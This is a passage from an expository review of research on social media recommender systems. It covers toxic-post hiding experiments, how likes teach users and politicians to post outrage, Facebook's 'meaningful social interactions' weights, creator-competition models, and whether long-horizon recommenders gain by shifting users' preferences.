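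*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, found that hiding toxic posts can harm users. In a study of 664 people, the researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, and symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding a similar number of random posts had no such effect, so the disruption alone does not explain the result. People also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for those whose feeds held more posts by ordinary acquaintances. The researchers suggest that people can still learn from hostile posts what their friends are arguing about. If that is right, people's engagement with toxic posts partly reflected something they valued, and a company that removed every post its users called unpleasant could make some of them worse off.

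### How far to trust what people say they want

Economists have long trusted what people do more than what they say. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who asks for less outrage and more science might be describing the person they would like to be.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared two recommenders, one trained to predict which news article a person would "actually" want to read and the other to predict which they would "ideally" want to read. The two picked different articles for 2,504 of the 6,488 people in the study. Within that group, 52% of those given the "actual" recommendation chose to read it, compared with 40% of those given the "ideal" one. Everyone then read the article they had been recommended,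 whether or not they had chosen it, and rated it on a seven-point scale.

| After reading | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The benefit of recommending articles that matched people's ideals persisted after they had read the article, which suggests the ideals were sincere. Before reading, people who got these recommendations had also said they would pay about 19% more a month for the service. But they enjoyed the article less, and enjoyment is also something people want. The study covered only one article per person and hypothetical payments, so it provides little evidence about what would happen after a month of such recommendations.

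Companies have longer records, and Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms discussed what they had learned. The experts agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use them in ranking, and that this can keep more users coming back. This suggests that survey answers are not just posturing. Making a feed less toxic also doesn't have to make it less pleasant. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users in which a more varied ranking reduced exposure to toxic posts and people still enjoyed the platform.

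Some users complain about their feeds but keep opening them. That behaviour is evidence of what they want, and in an experiment reported by Nature Asia (2026), X users who got the algorithmic feed engaged more with the platform. But returning to a feed shows only that it is better than staying away. In the numerical example above, the user with the more tempting feed gains 6 from each visit and sensibly keeps coming back, although a less tempting feed would give them 10.

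On Twitter the alternative was easier to reach, because users could switch to the chronological feed, and many presumably knew it. Participants in the audit rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, so staying with it was not necessarily a failure of self-control. They could dislike the political posts it chose and still prefer the feed as a whole. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) let people set the weights on different values themselves, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from the platform's. Users can't express preferences that specific by choosing between two ready-made feeds.

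## How does engagement feedback teach users and creators to post outrage and sensational content?

The audits of Twitter and X measured how ranking selects among existing posts. Ranking may also affect what people post next, because they can see which posts do well. That would change the posts available to everyone else, including people who have switched to a chronological feed.

The loop starts when a recommender shows a post to more people because it predicts the post will draw engagement. The author gets more likes, shares and followers than usual, and perhaps money, which gives them a reason to write another post like it. Rivals can see the same counts, so they have a reason to write similar posts too. A myopic recommender is enough to start this loop, which doesn't require the long-term planning or predictable users in Russell's account.

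The rewards are very uneven. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan cites TikTok figures showing that the top fifth of an account's videos gets 76% of its views, and that the most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as the account's median one. One big hit can be worth more to a creator than dozens of small improvements. But luck plays a large part in which posts spread. In a 2016 study, the best model explained no more than half of the variation in retweets and did hardly better than one that didn't use the tweets' content. Because the feedback is so noisy, creators may copy features of a hit that had nothing to do with its success.

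### Learning from likes

In psychology, reinforcement learning means that people and animals repeat behaviour that has been rewarded. In the standard theory, behaviour changes in response to the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

Let p be the chance that a user writes their next political post in an outraged style. Let r be the number of likes an outraged post receives, and V the number the user expected. A simple rule is that after each outraged post,

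p changes by 0.5 percentage points × (r − V)

V changes by 0.5 × (r − V)

Take an invented user who starts with p at 20% and expects 10 likes:

| Outraged post | Likes expected | Likes received | Gap | New value of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 30 | +20 | 30% |
| Second | 20 | 30 | +10 | 35% |
| Third | 25 | 30 | +5 | 37.5% |
| Fourth | 27.5 | 10 | −17.5 | 28.75% |

The first three posts all get 30 likes, but each has less effect than the one before because the user has come to expect the likes. If every post got 30 likes, p would level off at 40%. The fourth post does poorly and undoes half of what the user had learned.

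Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this pattern in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's US Supreme Court confirmation hearings. The other half, generally less political, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. The researchers trained a classifier to recognize moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish.

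When people got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they expressed 2–3% more of it the next day they tweeted. This estimate accounts for how often they tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how much feedback their other tweets got.

This is a small effect, and Brady and colleagues argue that it can build up over time and across a network. That claim calls for some caution because, under the learning rule, people learn nothing new from a reward they have come to expect. Consistent with this, people with a longer history on Twitter responded less to recent feedback. But this also means that the study could have missed larger changes when those people first joined.

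The researchers also tested the effect of prediction error directly by comparing each day's feedback on outrage with the previous week's average. Both groups expressed more outrage after a day of better feedback than expected. After a day of worse feedback than expected, the Kavanaugh group expressed less outrage, but the United group showed no reliable change. If people respond to pleasant surprises and ignore disappointments, luck alone could increase their outrage. In the example above, p would stay at 37.5% after the fourth post while expectations fell, so the next 30 likes would be a pleasant surprise again.

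Tweet histories cannot prove that the likes caused the outrage, because a scandal that gets worse over two days could produce both. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on a simulated Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their new "network", then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes, and participants learned to pick them. The odds of choosing outrage rose with each round by about 10% for those who had seen a neutral feed and about 4% for those who had seen an angry one.

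In the second experiment, participants earned likes for whichever style was normal in their network. Those whose network preferred neutral tweets learned to post them at least as readily as the others learned to post outrage, so outrage had no special advantage. Because participants had an incentive to collect likes, the experiments show that people can learn from likes what to post, but not how much they care about likes on their own accounts.

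### Learning from what others post

The 12 tweets had a larger immediate effect than the likes. People had worked out from them what was normal before anyone had rewarded them. Among those who had seen a feed that was three-quarters outrage, the odds were about five to one that their first choice would be an outraged tweet, while among those who had seen only neutral tweets, the odds were 1.7 to one in favour of neutral. On Twitter itself, people in more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, though people who like outrage may choose such networks.

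Ranking can therefore influence how people write even if they never look at their like counts. Twitter's algorithm selected angrier tweets, and a user who took them as typical would overestimate how much anger was normal. Readers also misjudge individual posts. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people saw more outrage in tweets than the people who wrote them reported feeling, and that this inflated readers' beliefs about how hostile the network's norms were. The experiment that hid toxic posts on three platforms fits this account, because participants who saw fewer such posts also wrote fewer.

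All of these results concern what people express. Brady and colleagues could not measure what the people in their 2021 study felt, and someone who has learned that outrage gets likes may express more of it without feeling any angrier.

### Which posts spread

Outrage can become a habit in this way only if outraged posts get a better reception than others. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that each additional word expressing both emotion and moral judgement was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern the researchers called "moral contagion". Burton, Cruz and Hahn questioned this evidence in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, arguing that correlations and ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to large, noisy social media datasets.

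Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) later repeated the analysis in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. Following a preregistered plan, they examined 849,266 messages and found 15% more shares per word. They then combined 27 studies from five laboratories, with 4.8 million observations in total, and estimated an increase of 13% per word (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%). At that rate, a post with four such words would get about 63% more shares than a post with none.

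The correlation is real but smaller than the first study suggested. A larger sample doesn't show that moral and emotional words cause the extra sharing, because people may use them mostly about events that others would share anyway. But the correlation could still teach people to post outrage, because a politician who gets more retweets for angry posts about big scandals may conclude that the anger was responsible.

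### Politicians

*Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) scored 1.3 million tweets by members of the US Congress with a classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 100, that a reader would find a text rude or disrespectful. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. Part of the rise came from uncivil politicians replacing civil ones, but individual politicians' scores also rose by about a quarter of a point a year.

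Over the same decade, incivility attracted more and more attention. In 2009, tweets with an incivility score of 100 got about twice as many retweets as tweets with a score of 0, and by 2019 they got nearly 15 times as many. Hardly any real tweets are at either extreme, but on the 2019 curve, a tweet with a score of 48, such as one that accused Virginia's governor of endorsing infanticide, would get about three times as many retweets as a tweet with a score of 6, which is still a large reward for someone whose job depends on attention.

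To test whether politicians responded to this reward, Frimer and colleagues divided each account's tweets into blocks of 50. They measured how strongly likes rose with incivility in one block, then how uncivil the next block was, controlling for the politician's earlier incivility. Politicians became more uncivil after periods when incivility had drawn an unusually strong response. A heated stretch of politics could produce the same pattern by making the public more receptive to attacks and politicians more willing to make them.

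The comparison with offline speech is stronger evidence. Incivility did not rise in speeches on the floor of Congress between 1995 and 2020 or in presidential debates between 1976 and 2016, as it should have if American politics had simply become ruder. Something about Twitter seems to have mattered, although it could have been the distance from one's opponents as much as the like counts. Incivility also rose by 28% in ordinary Americans' tweets, but Frimer and colleagues found that this did not account for the rise among politicians.

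Politicians who took likes as a sign of approval were probably mistaken. When Frimer and colleagues showed tweets to people away from Twitter, those people gave worse ratings to the tweets that had more likes. Uncivil tweets get more likes because retweets spread them to many more people, but they get fewer likes per retweet than civil ones. People seem to retweet them because they are entertaining. Like counts can therefore be a poor proxy for approval, just as engagement can be a poor proxy for a platform's goals.

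### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of a ranking change altering what people posted began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse wellbeing. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company was also motivated by a fall in likes, comments and reshares through 2017 and by staff fears that people might eventually stop using the site, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

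Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how close the people were. The points did not depend on whether people were conversing or quarreling. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant and applied no multipliers, those comments would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes.

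BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, used that post as his example in an email to Facebook in the autumn of 2018. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled to reach people. BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers similarly concluded that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage and sensationalism because it worked.

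According to their April 2019 report, the social media team of one Polish party estimated that half its posts had been negative before the change and 80% afterwards, and attributed the increase to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions towards what did well on Facebook.

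These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become nastier has an interest in blaming Facebook. One team's estimate is also much weaker evidence than a count of its posts would be. In Spain, insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began in autumn 2017, before the change, with clashes over Catalan independence, so the figure doesn't show that the change caused the rise. Still, parties in several countries gave the company the same explanation, which fits the incentives Facebook had created.

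In tests that August, the change had helped the business. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Meanwhile, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had become worse.

Facebook was slow to make corrections. Its data scientists traced part of the problem to a term that raised a post's score if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. In spring 2020 the company reduced this term for posts about health and civic affairs, after early tests showed that doing so limited false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg said he would not launch it if it meant a significant loss of MSI. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

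The company also changed the weight on emoji reactions. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of Washington Post reporting, Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff had tried to push bad posts down by halving their scores, but some posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports from leaked documents that a reaction was worth between zero and two points by September 2020. When Facebook finally set the weight on the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active on the site as before.

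That result is good evidence that the old weight did harm without benefiting the company. But it concerns what people saw, and neither Nieman Lab nor Hagey and Horwitz report whether the Polish party went back to writing positive posts.

### When creators compete

A mathematical model can show what competition does to posts when every creator adapts at once. In Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators decide how much quality (q) and how many gaming tricks (g) to put into a post. A trick is anything that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the reader, such as a misleading headline or gratuitous offence. In their simplest example,

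engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

value to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ is the effort a trick takes relative to the same amount of quality, and is always less than 1. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value of a post made with no effort. The platform shows the user the post with the highest engagement, but the user leaves if the value of that post is below zero. A creator gains 1 when the platform shows their post.

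Suppose that t and α are both 1 and γ is 0.1. A post made with no effort gives the user a value of 1. A rival can beat it by adding one unit of tricks, which takes 0.1 units of effort and reduces the user's value to 0. A third creator might beat the rival with 1.5 units of tricks, but must also add 0.5 units of quality to keep the user from leaving. Quality rises with tricks because it compensates the user for them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever users are alike and tricks take some effort, so higher-quality posts are also more sensational.

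With two creators who both choose their best strategies, these numbers give the following averages for the post the user reads:

| How the platform picks posts | Quality | Value to user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, tricks free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Random selection is better for users here than engagement ranking, although it gives creators no reason to make an effort. Under engagement ranking, competition uses up almost all the value a post could have had. Making tricks harder to use lowers quality, because creators who use fewer tricks have less to compensate for, but users in this example still gain slightly. Immorlica and colleagues also show that when users differ in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by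 engagement once creators have adapted.

The model makes the strong assumptions that users know what a post is worth to them before they read it and that a platform ranking by quality can measure quality. The result for random selection also requires α to be positive, which means that posts made with no effort are still worth reading. That may be true of a friend's holiday photographs but not of news.

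Immorlica and colleagues checked one prediction against the Twitter audit data, using a tweet's anger as a measure of tricks and its likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.13 among tweets the algorithm selected and 0.09 among those in the chronological feed. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, given what Frimer and colleagues found about uncivil tweets. The same correlation would appear if anger simply attracted likes.

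### Paying creators

Platforms can also reward posts with money. According to PPC Land, X's revenue-sharing programme based payments on total engagement until January 2026, then switched to counting views by paying subscribers in their home feeds. Under the new rule, a view of an infuriating post earned as much as a view of any other post, whether or not the reader replied. X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) that it was also more than doubling the money available.

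*X замінює стару програму розподілу доходів на винагороди за оригінальний контент* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes repeated attempts to repair X's revenue-sharing programme. In March, after complaints, Elon Musk paused a plan to give more weight to a creator's local audience. In April X cut payments to clickbait accounts and to accounts that mainly collect other people's posts. In August Allegra Jacchia of X said that the programme's incentives had become misaligned, and that creators should focus on adding new material instead of maximizing their payments. X stopped payments under the old programme after September 7.

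Its replacement, Original Content Rewards, opened to applications the next day. Creators need a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-feed views by verified users within 90 days, according to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026). Their posts must also be original, such as their own reporting, analysis, photographs, videos or memes, or commentary that adds something to other people's work.

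This removes the profit from copying a viral post, but original posts can still express anger. The threshold also depends on views, and X's ranking largely determines who gets them. X no longer pays directly for replies, but attracting them may still help a creator qualify.

### Learning, selection and what experiments miss

A small minority of accounts writes most of the hostile posts on social media. Even among members of Congress, the average tweet was civil. A 2–3% effect on ordinary users is therefore unlikely to explain much of the hostility people see, unless the effect is much larger among the few who post the most.

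But the supply of posts can become more hostile without anyone learning to write differently. Suppose that 95 calm users and five hostile ones each post once a day, and that each hostile post reaches three times as many people as a calm one. Hostile posts are then 5% of what people write and about 14% of what they see. If the calm users get discouraged and post half as often, while the hostile ones enjoy the attention and post twice as often, hostile posts become 17% of what people write and 39% of what they see. The turnover in Congress may be partly an example of this change in who posts, though voters also influenced it.

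Outrage can also get more engagement without a ranking algorithm. Twitter had almost no algorithmic ranking before 2016, yet in 2009 the most uncivil congressional tweets already got twice as many retweets as the most civil. Users' retweets are enough to start the feedback loop, as simulated networks without ranking also suggest. Ranking by predicted engagement can strengthen this existing reward, but Frimer and colleagues did not separate its effect on the later growth from the retweet button's.

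Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" and argues that most research looks for its effects in the wrong place. When an experiment changes the ranking for scattered users, both they and the control group still see posts that the old ranking has influenced. The experiment can therefore find little effect on users' opinions even if ranking has made the whole supply worse. The article is a commentary, and not every null result is a sign of hidden damage. Creators would also look for ways to exploit a new ranking, so a change that works for a few thousand volunteers might do less good once everyone had adapted to it.

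A better test would change the ranking for a whole country and count what parties and publishers posted before and after. Facebook came close to creating these conditions in 2020, when it was reducing the weight on chains of reshares in only a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. But both countries were soon in violent conflict, which would have made any change in their politicians' posts very hard to interpret.

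## Do deployed recommenders have a reason to change their users?

Even a myopic recommender can teach creators to post outrage. But Russell's predictability claim holds only if the software gains by changing the person who reads the feed, which depends on which of that person's later clicks count in training.

### Two objectives

Let s be everything the system has recorded about a user, a an item it could show, and r(s, a) the expected reward for showing it, such as the chance of a click. A myopic recommender picks the item with the highest

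immediate value = r(s, a)

A long-horizon recommender picks the item with the highest

long-term value = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s′ is a state the user might be in afterwards, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that showing the item leads to that state, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps. If γ is 0, the second formula reduces to the first.

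Changes in the user enter through P, which the myopic formula lacks. A myopic recommender therefore values two items equally if they have the same chance of a click, even if one leaves the user bored and the other leaves them wanting more. A long-horizon recommender would choose the second. To do so, it needs only data in which some histories lead to more clicks than others, not a concept of a preference.

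In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why such a system might gain by shifting preferences. More content may be available for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Neither reason is quite the same as predictability. They add that myopic recommenders can also shift preferences in undesirable ways, though these systems have no incentive to.

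### When changing the user pays

Suppose a user clicks the best available item with probability 0.5 at every step. The recommender could first show a different item, which the user clicks with probability 0.4 but which has a 0.3 chance of raising their click probability to 0.8 from then on. Showing it loses 0.1 expected clicks now and adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09 at each later step, so the total gain exceeds the loss after two later steps. If the chance of changing the user is only 0.01, each later step adds 0.003 expected clicks, and the gain takes 34 later steps to exceed the loss.

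| Later steps counted | Clicks, best item throughout | Clicks, other item first (conversion chance 0.3) | Clicks, other item first (conversion chance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.903 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.406 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.43 |
| 34 | 17.5 | 20.46 | 17.502 |

Thirty-four steps is not long. At the rate Narayanan calculated for TikTok, a user gets through 34 videos in about six minutes.

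Discounting makes the change harder to justify. With a discount factor of γ, all the later steps together count as much as γ/(1 − γ) undiscounted ones, which is 9 steps when γ is 0.9. Nine steps are more than enough to justify the change if the chance of conversion is 0.3, but far too few if it is 0.01. At 0.01, γ would have to exceed about 0.971.

It is easier if the recommender can show the second item repeatedly. A user with a 0.01 chance of conversion at each showing will convert after 100 showings on average, losing the recommender 10 clicks. Over 1,000 steps, the remaining 900 or so bring in about 270 extra clicks. This is close to what Russell describes, hundreds of nudges that each do very little.

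### Is the effect too small to learn?

The gain from changing users can matter even if it is much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like, because the recommender doesn't always have to choose between them. Sceptics in 2021 objected that the smaller gain would disappear beside the larger one, and in the noise. In the example, the recommender gives up 0.1 clicks to try for a conversion. If the user clicked the second item with probability 0.499 instead of 0.4, it would give up only 0.001 clicks, and even a 0.01 chance of conversion would make up for that after one later step. Near ties like this are probably common on a platform that picks from millions of items.

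A 0.01 chance of conversion raises the later click rate from 0.5 to 0.503. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 440,000 observations in each group to detect that difference reliably amid the noise. A large platform can easily collect that many, though not from any single user. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) write in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* that on short-video platforms a 0.01% improvement in retention, the share of users who come back, is statistically significant.

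But that figure comes from comparing whole ranking systems. It is much harder to work out which of the several hundred videos someone watched on Monday brought them back on Thursday. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central difficulty at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins. Return visits are rare and delayed, and earlier recommendations explain only part of them.

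Wang and colleagues also studied something like the conversion in the example. Of users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two. A model given only how a user's behaviour on the day between the two periods differed from their usual behaviour identified these future regulars moderately well, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Users who saved pins or explored related ones at length were more likely to become regulars, and those who skimmed many topics were less likely to.

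This is a change of habit, not necessarily of taste. It is also only a correlation, because someone about to redo a kitchen would save more pins and come back more often whatever Pinterest showed them. Still, the small size of such effects does not by itself prevent a system from learning them. The credit assignment problem does limit what a system can learn, and makes it more likely to learn patterns shared by many users than a strategy for changing one person.

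### What companies have published

Most public knowledge of long-horizon recommenders comes from papers by the companies' own engineers. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which push notifications to send. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the training of one of the models that nominate candidate videos on YouTube, and *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a change to the ranking of YouTube's homepage. Cai and colleagues worked on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app.

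Pinterest's engineers have written several of the newer papers. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a system on a video streaming platform, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes ranking pins by whether users will return to them. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender built at the Russian company VK.

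| System | Reward | Planning horizon | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauci and colleagues, Facebook notifications | Interactions and activity, minus a penalty for each notification | Discounted future; several weeks of training data for page administrators | "Significant", no figure |
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube candidates | User activity such as clicks and watch time | 4–10 hours | Viewing time +0.85% over an earlier RL version |
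| Ie and colleagues, YouTube homepage | Engagement | A number of days that they did not disclose | More engagement time than the myopic ranker |
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Quick return to the app, plus watch time and interactions | No end point; γ = 0.95 per session | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2%, next-day retention +0.053% |
| Ben Ayed and colleagues, video streaming | Weighted sum of predicted reactions | One session | Videos watched for over 10 seconds +15.81% |
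| *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Pinterest | Return visits to saved pins | Up to 7 days | Clicks on revisited pins +0.95% to +1.42% |
| Wang and colleagues, Pinterest | Later saves, downloads and screenshots | Rest of the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%, weekly users +0.1% |
| Matveev and colleagues, music | A like, plus a tenth of the share of the track played | One session; γ = 0.9 | Offline estimates only |

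YouTube's 0.85% gain came from a correction for recommending several videos at once. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an RL system that had the same reward, so the figure does not measure the value of looking ahead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the learned policy did not run the whole recommender. The policy nominated videos, and a separate model ranked them along with videos from many other sources.

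Ie and colleagues ran a better test of planning. They kept the inputs and network structure of YouTube's existing ranker but replaced its prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. Over three weeks, the new ranking increased users' engagement time per session, though the paper shows the size of the increase only in a chart.

Kuaishou's system is the closest to the one Russell describes. At each request, the software itself sets the weights on eight predictions, such as watch time, likes and comments. Engineers set the reward, which is mainly how soon the user opens the app again. A return 20 sessions ahead counts for about 36% as much as the next return. In an offline simulation, users came back after an average of 1.961 days with a basic version of the system that counted later sessions, and 2.001 days with one that counted only the current session. More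 recently, *SaFRO* (2026), a ranking method for Kuaishou's search results, uses a simulator to predict whether users will return the next day.

In Kuaishou's live test, the system's lead in app opens grew for about 100 days before levelling off. This slow rise would fit a system that was gradually changing people's habits, but the system was also still training during those months, and Cai and colleagues attribute the rise to that training. The comparison group used a different automated method for choosing weights, so the 0.45% difference is not purely the effect of planning.

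Most of the other horizons are much shorter. A recommender that counts rewards over 4–10 hours gains nothing by making someone more political next month, although it might do so by accident. The system with the largest gain in the table could not have learned to change lasting tastes, because Ben Ayed and colleagues trained it in a simulator that updates the user's recent reactions at each step but keeps the description of their general interests fixed for the whole session.

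We also cannot infer that a recommender plans ahead just because it uses RL. Matveev and colleagues note that two deployed RL recommenders, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a ranking model's scores and do not optimize long-term reward. Pinterest, by contrast, has looked ahead without RL. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict what a user will do later in the session, then added those predictions to the usual weighted sum. A weighted sum that includes such predictions is not myopic.

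### Changing users without narrowing them

A system can have a reason to change its users without having a reason to make them more predictable. Wang and colleagues tested a reward for engagement with pins unlike any of the user's known interests, by giving such pins double weight in training. They reasoned that people who find new uses for Pinterest are more likely to keep coming back. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. Some of those users may already have had the interest. Either way, the system gained from broader tastes, which are probably harder to predict.

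Optimizing for long-term reward can also make a recommender serve less junk. Ie and colleagues built a simulation in which poor documents shortened people's sessions. Their long-horizon recommenders chose much better documents than the myopic one did, and got more engagement as a result. That result depends on the design of the simulated users, just as the conversion example depends on its invented probabilities. A long-horizon recommender is optimized to choose whatever brings more reward later, and whether that means better content or a more compulsive user depends on how real people respond.

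### Selection without planning

A company can select for later effects even if its ranking software is myopic. Suppose engineers compare two rankers. The first always shows the best item from the earlier example. The second, because of an accidental difference in its weights, begins with the item that has a 0.3 chance of converting the user. If the test lasts one step, the first ranker wins by 0.5 clicks to 0.4. If it lasts 20 steps, the second wins by 11.61 to 10, and the company launches the ranker that changes users, even though neither ranker planned ahead.

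Platforms do run tests of this kind, called A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of the software. *Save, Revisit, Retain* reports one that lasted two months with about 12 million users in each group. At Pinterest, such results also led staff to redesign a ranking rule. Wang and colleagues had added a penalty for pins that people open and abandon within a second. The first results looked good, but over a longer period the less active users became less engaged and came back less often. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for those users and tuned the weights again. In a month-long test of the new version, time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

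In that case, selecting for retention seems to have corrected a mistake that hurt users. The same procedure would also have kept a change that raised retention by making users more compulsive, unless the change also raised a metric that staff were watching, such as the number of reports.

Tests are a less precise way to optimize a recommender than training, because they compare only a few versions that engineers have thought of, while training adjusts a model to billions of individual responses. An effect that appears after a test ends also cannot influence which version wins. But a company may run many tests over the years, and each winner becomes the starting point for the next.

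Repeated retraining can also lead a recommender to optimize for long-term value. Facebook's notification system at first performed about as well as the one it replaced, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions. Ie and colleagues explain why retraining can have this effect. Each new model estimates the long-term value of items under the previous ranking, and the ranker then favours the items with the highest estimates, so each round improves on the last.

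Retraining has a weaker effect when the model is myopic. Users whose tastes have changed so that they click more will supply more clicks to learn from, and the next model will serve those tastes better. That may help the change last, but it doesn't reward the model for causing it. Researchers have run small experiments on whether some forms of repeated training still give a myopic learner a hidden incentive to change its users.

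Finally, staff choose objectives with growth in mind, as they did with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula. A formula that brought people back by changing them would have looked as good in the growth figures as one that brought them back in some other way, so staff could have chosen it without wanting users to change.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The papers leave out much of what an outsider would need to answer this question. Ie and colleagues did not say how many days ahead their system looked. Gauci and colleagues gave no figure for the improvement in Facebook's notifications, and their paper does not cover its main feed. Companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, and a paper from 2018 or 2019 may describe software that has since been replaced. X has published a myopic formula, but outsiders cannot see which long-run results its staff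 look at when they change the weights.

Even complete disclosure of rewards and horizons would show only that recommenders have an incentive to change their users, not that they do. The live results from YouTube, Kuaishou and Pinterest measure activity, such as viewing time and return visits, which could rise because of better recommendations, a stronger habit or a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured how much recommenders harmfully influence preferences in practice.

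A company could test the predictability claim directly at the end of a long A/B test. It would give users from the myopic and long-horizon groups the same ranking and choice of posts, then check whether a newly trained model predicted one group's clicks more accurately. Kuaishou's test, which ran for more than 100 days, would have been a good opportunity for this.

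## What do simulations of preference manipulation show?

Companies can record users' clicks but not their preferences. In a simulation, researchers program the users, so they know each user's preferences at every step and can check whether a recommender has changed them. But the researchers must also decide how those preferences change, and much of the result depends on that decision.

### Users who drift towards convenient tastes

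Carroll and colleagues, a team that includes Russell, represent a user's preferences as a vector u (a list of numbers) and each item as a vector x. The value of an item to the user, which they treat as engagement, is

engagement = u · x

In the experiments, preferences and items are vectors that point in directions on a circle. If both vectors have length 1, an item that matches the user's preference exactly is worth 1, one at right angles to it is worth 0, and one opposite it is worth −1.

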